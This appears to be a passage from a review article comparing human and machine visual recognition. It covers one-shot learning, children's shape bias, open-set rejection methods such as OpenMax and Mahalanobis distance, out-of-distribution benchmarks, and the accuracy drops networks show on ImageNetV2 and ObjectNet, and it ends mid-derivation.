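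The researchers gave computer programs the same task after training them on other alphabets. A standard image-recognition network got 13.5% wrong, and a network designed to judge whether two pictures show the same thing got 8.0% wrong. The researchers' own program, which treats a character as a series of pen strokes and works out how someone might have drawn it, got 3.3% wrong. So a program can learn from one example too, but this one was built for handwriting and couldn't have learned to recognise a new animal.

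The experiment shows that people can work out from one example which differences matter (an extra stroke) and which don't (a shaky line). The 4.5% can't be taken as their error rate for learning new objects in general, because the characters were simple line drawings on a blank background and the participants had been reading and writing for most of their lives. They also only had to match a character they could see, not remember it later.

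### How children extend a new word

Children face this problem whenever an adult points at something and names it. The word could refer to the object's colour, its material, or everything of the same size. In 1988, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones taught two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults made-up words for unfamiliar objects, then asked which other objects the words applied to. All three groups gave shape more weight than size or texture, and this preference grew stronger with age. In the young children, it was much stronger when they were deciding what a word applied to than when they were grouping objects without one.

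The outlines that Rosch and colleagues traced help explain why this works. Members of a basic category overlap in shape much more than members of a general category, so a child who assumes that a new word covers things of the same shape will usually be right about ordinary objects, but sometimes wrong, especially about categories like lamps, which come in many shapes.

Children can also group things before they can name them. Rosch and colleagues showed three-year-olds sets of three pictures, such as two cats and a car, and asked which two were the same kind of thing. The children chose correctly 99% of the time but could correctly name only 65% of the pairs. When the matching pictures shared only a general kind, such as a cat and a fish, the children chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Counting the names people know therefore misses some of the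 kinds they can tell apart.

### Objects with no name and categories with no fixed members

People can say something useful about an object even when they have no category for it. Biederman reports that people shown a drawing of an invented object, made of blocks, cylinders and a funnel, recognise at once that it isn't anything familiar, and almost all describe its parts in the same way. After a while they can also say what it resembles, and he suggests a poor version of a New York hot dog cart. This is a demonstration with one drawing and no error rates, so we can't tell from it how reliably people notice that something is unfamiliar. But it illustrates responses that aren't possible when choosing among a thousand names, such as "I don't know what that is" or "it's a bit like a cart".

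People also make up categories to suit a purpose, such as things to sell at a garage sale. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou called these ad hoc categories in 1983. Their members needn't look alike or share many attributes, and people don't usually have the category stored in memory beforehand. Barsalou found that ad hoc categories still have better and worse examples, much as a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. His evidence was more about how people think about named things than how they see them. Someone looking for something to hammer in a tent peg may first recognise a shoe and a rock, and then reason about which would work.

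Even so, ad hoc categories make it hard to see how any fixed list could be complete. A list could include "shoe", "rock" and, with enough effort, every species of bird, but it couldn't include every purpose that someone might have tomorrow. To answer a new question of this kind about a picture, a program would need to combine what it recognises with knowledge of what the objects can do, and a label from a list supplies only the first.

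## What does a fixed-list classifier do with something that is not on its list?

A fixed-list classifier gives an unlisted object the name of something on its list, often with a high probability. Researchers have developed several ways to make it reject such images, which work fairly well when the object is very different from everything on the list but often fail when it resembles something on the list. Training on more categories helps, but even a list of 21,841 categories leaves things out.

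### A red panda among cats, dogs and trucks

Suppose someone trains a network on three categories (cat, dog and truck) and then shows it a red panda. The animal has fur and pointed ears, so the network might produce a score of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{cat}} = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^2 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{63.0} \approx 0.87$$

The classifier gives cat 0.87, dog 0.12 and truck 0.02. The 0.87 means only that cat is by far the best of the three answers, not that the animal has an 87% chance of being a cat, because softmax has no option for "none of these".

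Softmax also exaggerates small differences between scores. If the score for cat were 5 instead of 4, its probability would rise to 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its top answer an average probability of 0.91 (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*).

Adding a category called "other" and training the network on pictures of other things is only a partial remedy. Bendale and Boult (2016) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that this covers only the things someone thought to include, and that nobody can collect examples of everything else.

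### Open-set recognition

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem its first formal definition. In open-set recognition, some of the test images belong to categories that were absent from training. The program has to name the known categories correctly and label everything else "unknown". They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}} + N_{\text{target}}}}$$

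Here $N_{\text{train}}$ is the number of categories in training, $N_{\text{target}}$ is the number the program has to identify, and $N_{\text{test}}$ is the number that appear in the test. For a network trained on ImageNet-1k, $N_{\text{train}}$ and $N_{\text{target}}$ are both 1,000. If the test contains only those categories, openness is 0%. Adding 1,000 unlisted categories raises it to 18%, and adding 10,000 instead raises it to 59%.

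Openness is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends most on how similar the unknown things are to the known ones. When Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, increased the number of randomly chosen unlisted categories from 1,000 to 10,000, rejection got worse by only about 0.6 percentage points. When they kept the number at 1,000 but chose categories close to the listed ones in the ImageNet tree instead of distant ones, it got worse by 5 to 6 points.

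Scheirer and colleagues also explain why ordinary classifiers have this problem. Training draws borders between categories but not around them, so everything on the cat side of the border counts as a cat, however little it resembles the cats in the training images. They call the regions far from any training example open space, and they measure the risk for one category as

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

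where $f(x)$ is 1 wherever the program answers "cat" and 0 elsewhere, *O* is the open space, and $S_O$ is a larger region that also includes the training examples. The result is the share of the program's "cat" territory that has no cats nearby. A good program keeps this share low while still recognising real cats.

### Ways to reject an image

The simplest method, which Hendrycks and Gimpel tested on small datasets, is to reject an image if its highest softmax probability falls below some threshold. In one test, the network knew ten categories, and the unknown images were photographs of scenes. The network gave these scenes a high top probability, 72% on average, but a randomly chosen image from the ten categories had a higher top probability than a randomly chosen scene about 95% of the time. Researchers call this percentage the AUROC. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect method gives 100%.

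A threshold also has to let listed images through. Researchers commonly set it so that 95% of them pass, then report the false-accept rate, which is the share of unlisted images that also pass. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that, for two ImageNet networks, passing 95% of listed images required a threshold of only 38%. The red panda, at 87%, would pass that threshold.

Vaze and colleagues recommend using the highest raw score instead, because softmax discards the overall size of the scores. For example, a clear photograph of a cat might produce scores of 10, 8 and 6. Softmax turns these into the same probabilities as the red panda's 4, 2 and 0, but a threshold of 7 on the highest raw score would accept the cat and reject the red panda.

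Other methods measure distances between features, the numbers $h(x)$ that the network computes before the scores. The program averages the features of the training images in each category *k* to get a centre $\mu_k$, and rejects an image that is too far from every centre. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d_k(x)^2 = (h(x) - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_k)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary within categories and how they vary together. A difference counts for more in a feature that hardly varies among training images. A red panda might get a high score for cat because of its fur, yet have a combination of features unlike any cat's.

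Bendale and Boult's method, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a layer that includes an "unknown" category. It works in four steps:

1. For each category, average the scores of the training images that the network classified correctly. Pictures of hammerhead sharks, for example, also get fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs.
2. Measure how far each of these training images is from the average, and fit a curve for extreme values (a Weibull distribution) to the largest distances.
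3. For a new image, use the curve to estimate how likely it is to be an outlier in each of the top-scoring categories. Multiply each of those scores $v_k$ by a weight $\omega_k$ between 0 and 1, which is lower the more the image looks like an outlier.
4. Give everything that was taken away to the "unknown" category, and apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one.

The new scores are

$$\hat{v}_k = \omega_k v_k, \qquad \hat{v}_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_k v_k(1 - \omega_k)$$

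Suppose the red panda's weights are 0.3 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 1 for truck. The scores become 1.2, 1.0 and 0, and "unknown" gets the 2.8 removed from cat plus the 1.0 removed from dog, or 3.8. Softmax then gives "unknown" 86% and cat 6%.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 80,000 images: 50,000 validation images, 15,000 images from categories that the organisers had dropped from the contest, and 15,000 artificial patterns designed to fool networks. OpenMax got 3,450 more images right than the best threshold on softmax probabilities. It was especially good at rejecting the artificial patterns. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that it may accept an unlisted shark, whose scores can be very similar to those of a listed one.

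OpenMax doesn't seem to have an advantage on harder tests with real photographs. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), OpenMax wrongly accepted 89% of the images from unlisted categories similar to those in ImageNet-1k, compared with 86% for a threshold on the top probability.

### Unlisted test images that show listed objects

To test rejection, researchers need images that show nothing on the list. These can be hard to find because a thousand categories cover much of what appears in photographs.

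ImageNet-O, a well-known example, has 2,000 images from ImageNet categories outside the 1,000 on the list. Its makers chose images that a ResNet-50 network confidently assigned to a listed category, and they assumed those answers were wrong. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 of the images at random and found that, excluding unclear cases, 20.2% showed something on the list. Some of the supposedly unlisted categories overlap with listed ones, as an "analytical balance" is a kind of scale. Other images have a listed object in the background.

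| Test set | Images showing a listed object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy (categories far from the listed ones) | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard (categories close to the listed ones) | 41.6% |
| Categories dropped from the contest, used by Bendale and Boult | 26.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Selecting images by a network's confident errors could make this problem worse, since a network may be confident because it has correctly recognised a listed object. Guo found a similar effect within the ImageNet validation set, where 61% of the images that all 66 networks got wrong were mislabelled. But ImageNet-O has fewer listed objects than several test sets built without this selection, so overlapping categories are probably a bigger cause than the selection.

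These mistakes can penalise better networks. In one test image, the main subject is a flying fox, which isn't on the list, but the oranges in the background are. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges, and this counted as an error. ResNet-50 labelled the picture "squirrel monkey" with a low probability, which counted as a successful rejection.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 unlisted categories. They checked every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of a listed object. But ImageNet-O is still in use, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a valuable benchmark.

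### How well rejection works

The next table gives false-accept rates from *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) for Swin-T, a medium-sized network. Each method accepts 95% of listed images. The last row shows the paper's own method, which had the lowest average rate across the five test sets.

| Method | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 80.9% | 61.2% | 37.3% |
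| Distance to nearest training images | 87.4% | 59.3% | 31.9% |
| Vendi Novelty Scores | 70.0% | 41.9% | 15.2% |

The plants are much easier to reject than the categories in SSB-hard, which are close to listed ones. Other networks show the same pattern. For example, *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that one method on ResNet-50 has an AUROC of about 95% for the plants but 73% for SSB-hard.

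The SSB-hard figures make rejection look worse than it is, because about 42% of the images there show listed objects, which a good program should accept. Still, even if Swin-T accepted all of those, it must also have accepted about half of the images without listed objects when using the best method, and about two-thirds when using the top probability. The NINCO figures are also high, and they don't have this problem.

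Stronger networks are better at rejecting objects that are not on their list. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested 21 rejection methods on a large version of EVA-02, a network trained on many more pictures than ImageNet-1k contains. The best method accepted 33.1% of the images in SSB-hard, and 24.0% of those in a small sample of it from which Bitterwolf and colleagues had removed images of listed objects.

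But the same network accepted 65.0% of the images in a new test set of 655, all taken from ImageNet's own validation set and showing nothing on the list. These images are probably difficult because they came from the same searches as the images of listed categories, and people had accepted them as examples of those categories. The researchers also picked the best of the 21 methods separately for each test set after seeing the results, so someone who had to choose a method in advance would probably do worse.

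Acceptance rates differ widely between categories. In the study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, the best combination of network and method accepted 27.5% of NINCO's images on average, but it accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, often as bagels.

Some methods also fail on very simple images. A ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1k accepted every plain black, white or grey picture when it used the Mahalanobis distance, but rejected them all when it used a threshold on the top probability. This weakness matters in practice because a camera with a covered lens could easily produce a black picture.

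### Does higher accuracy bring better rejection?

Vaze and colleagues found that networks that were more accurate on their own categories also tended to be better at detecting unlisted ones. On small datasets, the correlation between a network's accuracy on known categories and its AUROC for rejecting unknown ones was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unlisted categories were similar to the listed ones and 0.63 when they were dissimilar.

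Their explanation is that more accurate networks tend to have better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the answers a network gives a 70% probability are right. If low probabilities are a more reliable sign of error, they should also be a better sign that something is unknown.

Vaze and colleagues took the standard small network for these tests, trained it longer with more varied images, and rejected images as unknown when the classifier's highest raw score was low. On a test with 20 known and 180 unknown categories, the AUROC rose from 57.7% to 83.0%, above the best specialised methods at the time. Some of the apparent gains from complicated rejection methods may therefore have come from training a better classifier.

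Later results weaken the link. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that more accurate networks were better at rejecting unlisted images when the program used a threshold on the top probability, but the relationship disappeared when each network used the rejection method that worked best for it. Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, one with 81.1% top-1 accuracy accepted 57.1% of the unlisted images, and one with 85.1% accuracy accepted 56.9%.

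The two studies used different test images and methods. The ImageNet tests by Vaze and colleagues contained many objects that were on the classifier's list, which could have distorted the correlation. Higher accuracy seems to help with the simplest methods, but it doesn't seem safe to conclude that raising accuracy on ImageNet-1k will solve the problem.

### Does a longer list solve the problem?

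The thousand categories in ImageNet-1k include the red panda, so a network trained on them can choose the right label for one. Would a long enough list remove the need for the classifier to reject inputs?

In 2010, Jia Deng, Alexander Berg, Kai Li and Fei-Fei Li tested the classifiers of the time on more than 10,000 ImageNet categories. The best one labelled about 6% of the images correctly, which was far better than guessing (about 0.01%) but much worse than the same methods did on shorter lists. They also found that closely related categories were harder to tell apart than the same number of unrelated ones, and longer lists tend to include more closely related categories. These classifiers predate the networks that won the ImageNet contest from 2012 on, so the 6% is not a good guide to what is possible now.

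Bitterwolf and colleagues provide better evidence about modern networks. They compared two versions of a vision transformer, a common type of network. One was trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the other was trained first on the full ImageNet database and then on ImageNet-1k. With the best rejection method for each, the version trained only on ImageNet-1k accepted 57.1% of NINCO's images, and the other accepted 27.5%.

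The extra training probably helped because learning many categories produces features that separate objects better in general, and not simply because the second network had already seen the unlisted things. Some of NINCO's categories appear in the full database and some don't, and the researchers noticed no substantial difference in how much the extra training helped with each. But more data doesn't always help. Several networks trained on other large collections were surprisingly poor at rejecting unlisted things, even though they had some of the highest accuracies in the study.

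A longer list can also include the right name for the object. A classifier that could choose any category in the full database labelled 92% of the Galápagos fur seals "fur seal" and only 6% "sea lion".

However, the extra categories overlap, because the full database includes general categories as well as the specific ones below them. It also has a "police dog" category whose pictures mostly show German shepherds. Softmax divides a fixed total of probability among these categories, even when several of them are correct. A classifier trained on the full database can also still encounter things that are not on its list.

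### How people compare

None of these studies gives a score for people on the same images. Bitterwolf and colleagues judge that the fur seals are hard for people too and that the doughnuts are more obvious, but they did not measure this. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (2023) lists research that measures human perception to improve programs, which is different from comparing people and programs directly on ImageNet-scale tests.

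Such a comparison would be hard to set up fairly. As in the earlier labelling tests, people would have to remember the list, and even Bitterwolf and colleagues displayed a network's top five guesses next to each image as a reminder. Someone might recognise a giraffe at once but not remember whether it is on the list. A fairer test might be to teach people and a network the same small set of unfamiliar objects, then mix in others and ask which are new.

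### Rejecting, naming and learning

A classifier that answers "unknown" to a giraffe, a rose and a blank wall avoids mislabelling them, but it gives all three the same answer, whereas a person would recognise each one. To name the giraffe, it needs a category for giraffes or a way to answer in free text, as multimodal language models do.

Bendale and Boult suggest that a person could label the rejected images so that the program could learn new categories, such as the giraffe, from them. This is known as open-world recognition. A program that compares distances can add the giraffe without retraining, by averaging the features of a few labelled giraffes and using the result as a new centre. This is closer to how people learn from a few examples, but it only works if the features the network learned from other categories also distinguish giraffes from everything else.

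## Does accuracy hold on new photographs of the same categories?

Networks trained on ImageNet-1k lose 11 to 14 percentage points of top-1 accuracy on new photographs collected by the original procedure. About half of that loss seems to come from the labels, because it disappears when any correct label for a photograph counts. The rest is a weakness in the networks, since trained people lose almost nothing on the same photographs. Networks lose far more when objects appear at odd angles or in unexpected places.

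### Repeating the recipe

For almost a decade, researchers had compared their networks on the same ImageNet images, and some worried that the networks had become good at those images in particular. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built a second test set, ImageNetV2, as similar to the first as they could. They searched Flickr, a photo-hosting site the original team had also used, and considered only pictures from a similar period, because objects such as cars and mobile phones had changed since.

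Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the pictures, as in the original procedure. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who accepted it is called its selection frequency. Workers also judged some of the original validation images, so those had selection frequencies too. For each category, the researchers drew ten new pictures with a spread of selection frequencies similar to that of the original images. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, so did four of the ten new ones. Finally, the researchers checked the pictures by hand and removed the incorrect ones, leaving a test set of 10,000.

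Every model tested did worse on the new photographs. The last row of the table shows an older method that doesn't use a neural network.

| Model | Original images (top-1, %) | ImageNetV2 (top-1, %) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, the best model tested | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

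The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, which cancelled out about five years of progress in the contest.

### Did researchers overfit to the test set?

Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write $A_S$ for a model's accuracy on the original test images and $A_D$ for its accuracy on everything from the source those images came from. $A_{S'}$ and $A_{D'}$ are the same quantities for the new test. Then

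$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

The first part is overfitting to the test set. Networks don't train on the validation images, but researchers try many designs and keep those that score best on them, so they may choose designs that suit the quirks of those images. The middle part is the difference between the two sources of pictures. The last part is chance, which is unlikely to exceed about one percentage point with 10,000 pictures.

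If overfitting were the main cause, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of selection. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. A straight line fits their results well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

The slope of 1.11 means that a model that scores 10 points higher on the original images tends to score about 11 points higher on the new ones. The ranking hardly changed. PNASNet went from first place to third, a close competitor went from fourth to first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th.

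Part of the reason may be that the networks are so alike. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), a review of the remaining errors on ImageNet, cites evidence that a more accurate network's mistakes are typically a subset of a less accurate one's. If new designs mostly fix old mistakes without adding new ones, a design is unlikely to come first by luck.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount. This seems unlikely, because the overfitting would have to hurt a method from before the era of neural networks as much as it hurt networks that came after years of tuning.

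### How the choice of pictures changes the score

The remaining factor is the pictures themselves. Recht and colleagues made two other test sets from the same pool of Flickr pictures, changing only the rule for selecting from the pictures that workers had judged.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
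| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, which is as large as the range across nearly all the neural networks since AlexNet on the original images. The networks are much more accurate on pictures that nearly all workers accept.

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in this experiment, so ImageNetV2 should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed why it could be harder anyway. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would accept a picture. A mediocre picture that 60% of people would accept may, by luck, get eight votes out of ten. The unfiltered Flickr results contain more mediocre pictures than the original validation set, which the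 organisers had already filtered. So when a new picture and an original both get eight votes, the new one is more likely to have got them by luck.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of this effect with a simple model, in which the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions with parameters $(\alpha + 1, \beta)$ for the original images and $(\alpha, \beta)$ for the Flickr pool. If *n* workers judge each picture, the frequencies in the new test set are a mixture of the two:

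$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}\, p_{\text{orig}} + \frac{\alpha + \beta}{n + \alpha + \beta}\, p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

With ten workers and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the new test set is 71% like the originals and 29% like the unfiltered pool. More workers would reduce the 29% but never bring it to zero.

To measure the real effect, they had 40 workers judge each picture in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of the original images. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new pictures, so ImageNetV2 was indeed harder. They then estimated how accurate each network would have been if the two sets had matched:

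$$A_{\text{adjusted}} = \int E\left[f(x) \mid s(x) = s\right]\, p_{\text{orig}}(s)\, ds$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 if the network gets a picture right and 0 otherwise, and $s(x)$ is the picture's true selection frequency. The formula averages the network's accuracy on new pictures at each selection frequency, weighted by how common that frequency is among the originals. This reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The slope of the line also fell to 1.01, which means later networks improved about as much on the new pictures as on the originals, so there is still no sign that overfitting grew over time.

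The correction shows which pictures cause the drop, but the drop could still reflect a real weakness in the network. Selection frequency doesn't distinguish between two reasons workers may reject a picture. The label may be wrong, in which case the network's "mistake" is a measurement problem, or the object may be small or partly hidden, which a good recogniser should cope with.

### Pictures with more than one right answer

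Top-1 accuracy counts only the labelled object as correct, so scores will fall if ImageNetV2 contains more pictures with several objects, even if the networks recognise each object just as well. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on 315 networks in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. Some had nearly 89% top-1 accuracy on the original images, compared with PNASNet's 82.9%. Their top-1 accuracy on ImageNetV2 was still 6 to 14 points lower, so newer designs had not removed the drop.

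When the researchers accepted any valid label, the gap shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 networks it was less than one point. They also tried a measure that gives the network as many guesses as the picture has labels and checks them against the full set. The gap on this measure was 0 to 6 points, but that range is hard to interpret because the formula in the paper can't have produced the reported scores. The formula counts agreement across all 1,000 categories, including the hundreds that are neither in the picture nor among the guesses, so even a network that got every guess wrong would score above 98%. The best networks' reported scores on one test were only 67% to 75%.

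The any-valid-label result has a different weakness, which is that the labels for the two test sets come from separate annotation projects. The original images use the ReaL labels, and ImageNetV2 uses those from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). If the second group of annotators accepted labels more readily, a network would get credit for more of its answers on ImageNetV2, and the gap would shrink for that reason alone. Anzaku and colleagues found more than one valid label for about 48% of the pictures in ImageNetV2, but for only 16% of the originals. In smaller samples they cite, where Shankar and colleagues annotated both test sets themselves, the shares were much closer, at 34.4% and 30.0%.

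Multiple labels explain part of the drop in accuracy, but probably less than this study suggests. Its conclusion that networks on average do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 overstates its results, which still show accuracy gaps for most networks.

Only four networks had a gap below one point on both of the new measures, and all four belong to the VOLO family, which was trained only on the ImageNet-1k benchmark. During training, another network labelled separate patches of each picture, so VOLO learned from more than one label per image. This suggests that some of the weakness comes from the single labels used in training and not from the photographs, though this evidence depends on the same two sets of annotations.

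### How much of the drop is real?

The study by Shankar and colleagues is the best guide here, because the same people judged the answers for both test sets. When several labels could count as correct for each picture, the networks lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 instead of the usual 11 to 14, while the accuracy of each of the five trained people changed by less than one point. This suggests roughly half of the original drop was a measurement problem and the rest was a failure to generalise.

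Some of the measurement problem is mislabelling. Guo found that 66 networks all missed 726 of the 10,000 pictures in ImageNetV2, and that 67% of these, nearly 5% of the test set, had a wrong label. In the original validation set, a little over 2% of pictures were both mislabelled and missed by every network. Such pictures could therefore account for about 2.5 points of the drop in accuracy, although different annotators corrected the two sets.

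Engstrom and colleagues' figure of 3.6 points is lower than 5 to 8, but the two measure different things. The 3.6 points are what networks would lose if the new pictures were as widely accepted as the old ones. The trained labellers also saw the harder pictures, and they didn't lose accuracy. The corrections for selection frequency and for labels overlap, since a picture with a doubtful label will get fewer votes, so it would be wrong to subtract both.

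The human result is limited because each person labelled only 1,000 pictures from each test set, so a true drop of a point or two might not have shown up. But Recht and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark with ten categories. Networks lost 3 to 15 points on a new version of it, while people did about equally well on the old and new pictures that networks most often got wrong.

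### Objects at odd angles and in other forms

ImageNetV2 changes as little as possible, whereas ObjectNet, a test set that Andrei Barbu and colleagues introduced in 2019, deliberately varies the setting, the object's orientation and the camera angle. Photographs posted online tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong. Barbu and colleagues instead paid people to photograph household objects at home, with instructions about which room to use, how to turn the object, and where to hold the camera. A picture might show a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, of which 113 are also in ImageNet-1k. On those 113 kinds, networks scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

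Ali Borji objected that many of the photographs contain other objects, which a network might reasonably name. When he cropped each picture to the labelled object, the networks' accuracy rose considerably. But Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that a substantial drop remained.

Some of the drop on ObjectNet may come from objects that nobody could recognise. The photographers knew what they were photographing, so the labels are usually literally right, but a viewer may not be able to tell what the object is. Guo had one person check a sample of ObjectNet pictures from a collection of especially hard images, and the person disagreed with 66% of the labels they could decide on. This can't be taken as the rate for all of ObjectNet, since a model had already failed on all of those pictures. Shankar and colleagues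 didn't test their labellers on ObjectNet, so the drop can't be divided as it can for ImageNetV2. But it seems much too large to be mainly a labelling problem, especially as so much of it remained after the cropping.

Other test sets change the form of the picture or select for difficulty:

- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white drawings for each of the 1,000 categories.
- ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 of the categories.
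- ImageNet-A has ordinary photographs from 200 categories that a ResNet-50 network got wrong.

### Effective robustness

A network can do better on these tests simply because it is better at recognising objects in general. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. One scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the new one, while the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the new test, but its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

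To separate the two effects, they fit a line to the scores of 78 ordinary networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The line gives a predicted accuracy on the new test, $\beta(x)$, for any accuracy *x* on the original one. They call the difference between a model's actual and predicted accuracy its effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is the model's accuracy on the original test and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the new test. If the line predicts 60% and the model scores 68%, its effective robustness is 8 points. An ordinary network has about zero effective robustness, even if it is very accurate.

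High effective robustness isn't enough to make a model useful. The researchers tested networks on video frames that people see as nearly identical. Networks trained to resist deliberate tampering with pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such test. But among ResNet-50 networks, those trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on the difficult frames than those with ordinary training. Their accuracy dropped less between frames mainly because it was lower to begin with.

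Taori and colleagues compared 204 models, many of which used techniques meant to make them more robust. Almost none of these techniques helped on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Training on much more data sometimes helped a little. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. A third, trained on 300 million pictures, had −0.2.

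Results were better on pictures that were not photographs. On ImageNet-R, some models with extra training data had an effective robustness of up to 29 points. Some models without extra data also did well. AdvProp, for instance, had an effective robustness of 7.5 points. Its accuracy was 57.8%, the highest for any model without extra data in 2020.

The researchers also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet-1k, some with as little as a thirty-second of the images or an eighth of the categories. This made the networks less accurate but didn't change their effective robustness on ImageNetV2. If the same holds for larger datasets, adding more photographs of the same kind would raise both scores without bringing them closer together than the line predicts. But the experiment didn't use any dataset larger than ImageNet-1k, so it can't show what happens with much larger collections.

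### Why the old score predicts the new one

The line fits ordinary networks closely. Their accuracy on the original images explains almost all the variation in their accuracy on ImageNetV2 ($r^2$ = 1.00 after rounding) and 95% of it on ObjectNet, even though ObjectNet's pictures are so different. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues found similar relationships for satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. The relationships held across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

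Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model that would produce such a line. Suppose each picture has a difficulty, and the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Each network *j* has a skill $s_j$, and it is more likely to get a picture right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. Its accuracy on the whole test is then

$$\text{acc}_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

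where $\Phi$ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the new test has the same spread but is harder on average, every network moves down the curve by the same distance. A distance of 0.34 turns the best network's 82.9% into 73%, AlexNet's 56.5% into 43%, and the Fisher vectors' 35.1% into about 23.5%. The real scores were 72.2%, 44.0% and 24.1%. So one number for how much harder the pictures are comes close to predicting all three drops.

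Recht and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, but it helps in interpreting the human results. If ImageNetV2 were also harder for people by this amount, someone who got 95% on the original images would get about 90% on the new ones. The five trained labellers showed no such drop. Evidently, the features that make a picture difficult differ somewhat between networks and people.

The line has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relationship for some artificial distortions and for microscope images of tissue from different hospitals. The best-known exceptions among models are those trained on pictures and captions from the web, such as CLIP, which can lie well above the line.

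The line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-A accuracy bends for a different reason. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong, so networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate networks, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The way the researchers chose the pictures partly explains both the very low scores and the rapid improvement that followed.

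### Test sets made of mistakes

When networks do well on a test, researchers often make a harder one by keeping only the pictures that networks get wrong. But a network also appears to be wrong when the label is wrong. Guo measured how often this happens by filtering ImageNet's validation images in this way and checking the results against the corrected labels. About 11.1% of all the original labels are wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on the 1,892 images that all 66 networks missed.

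The arithmetic is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

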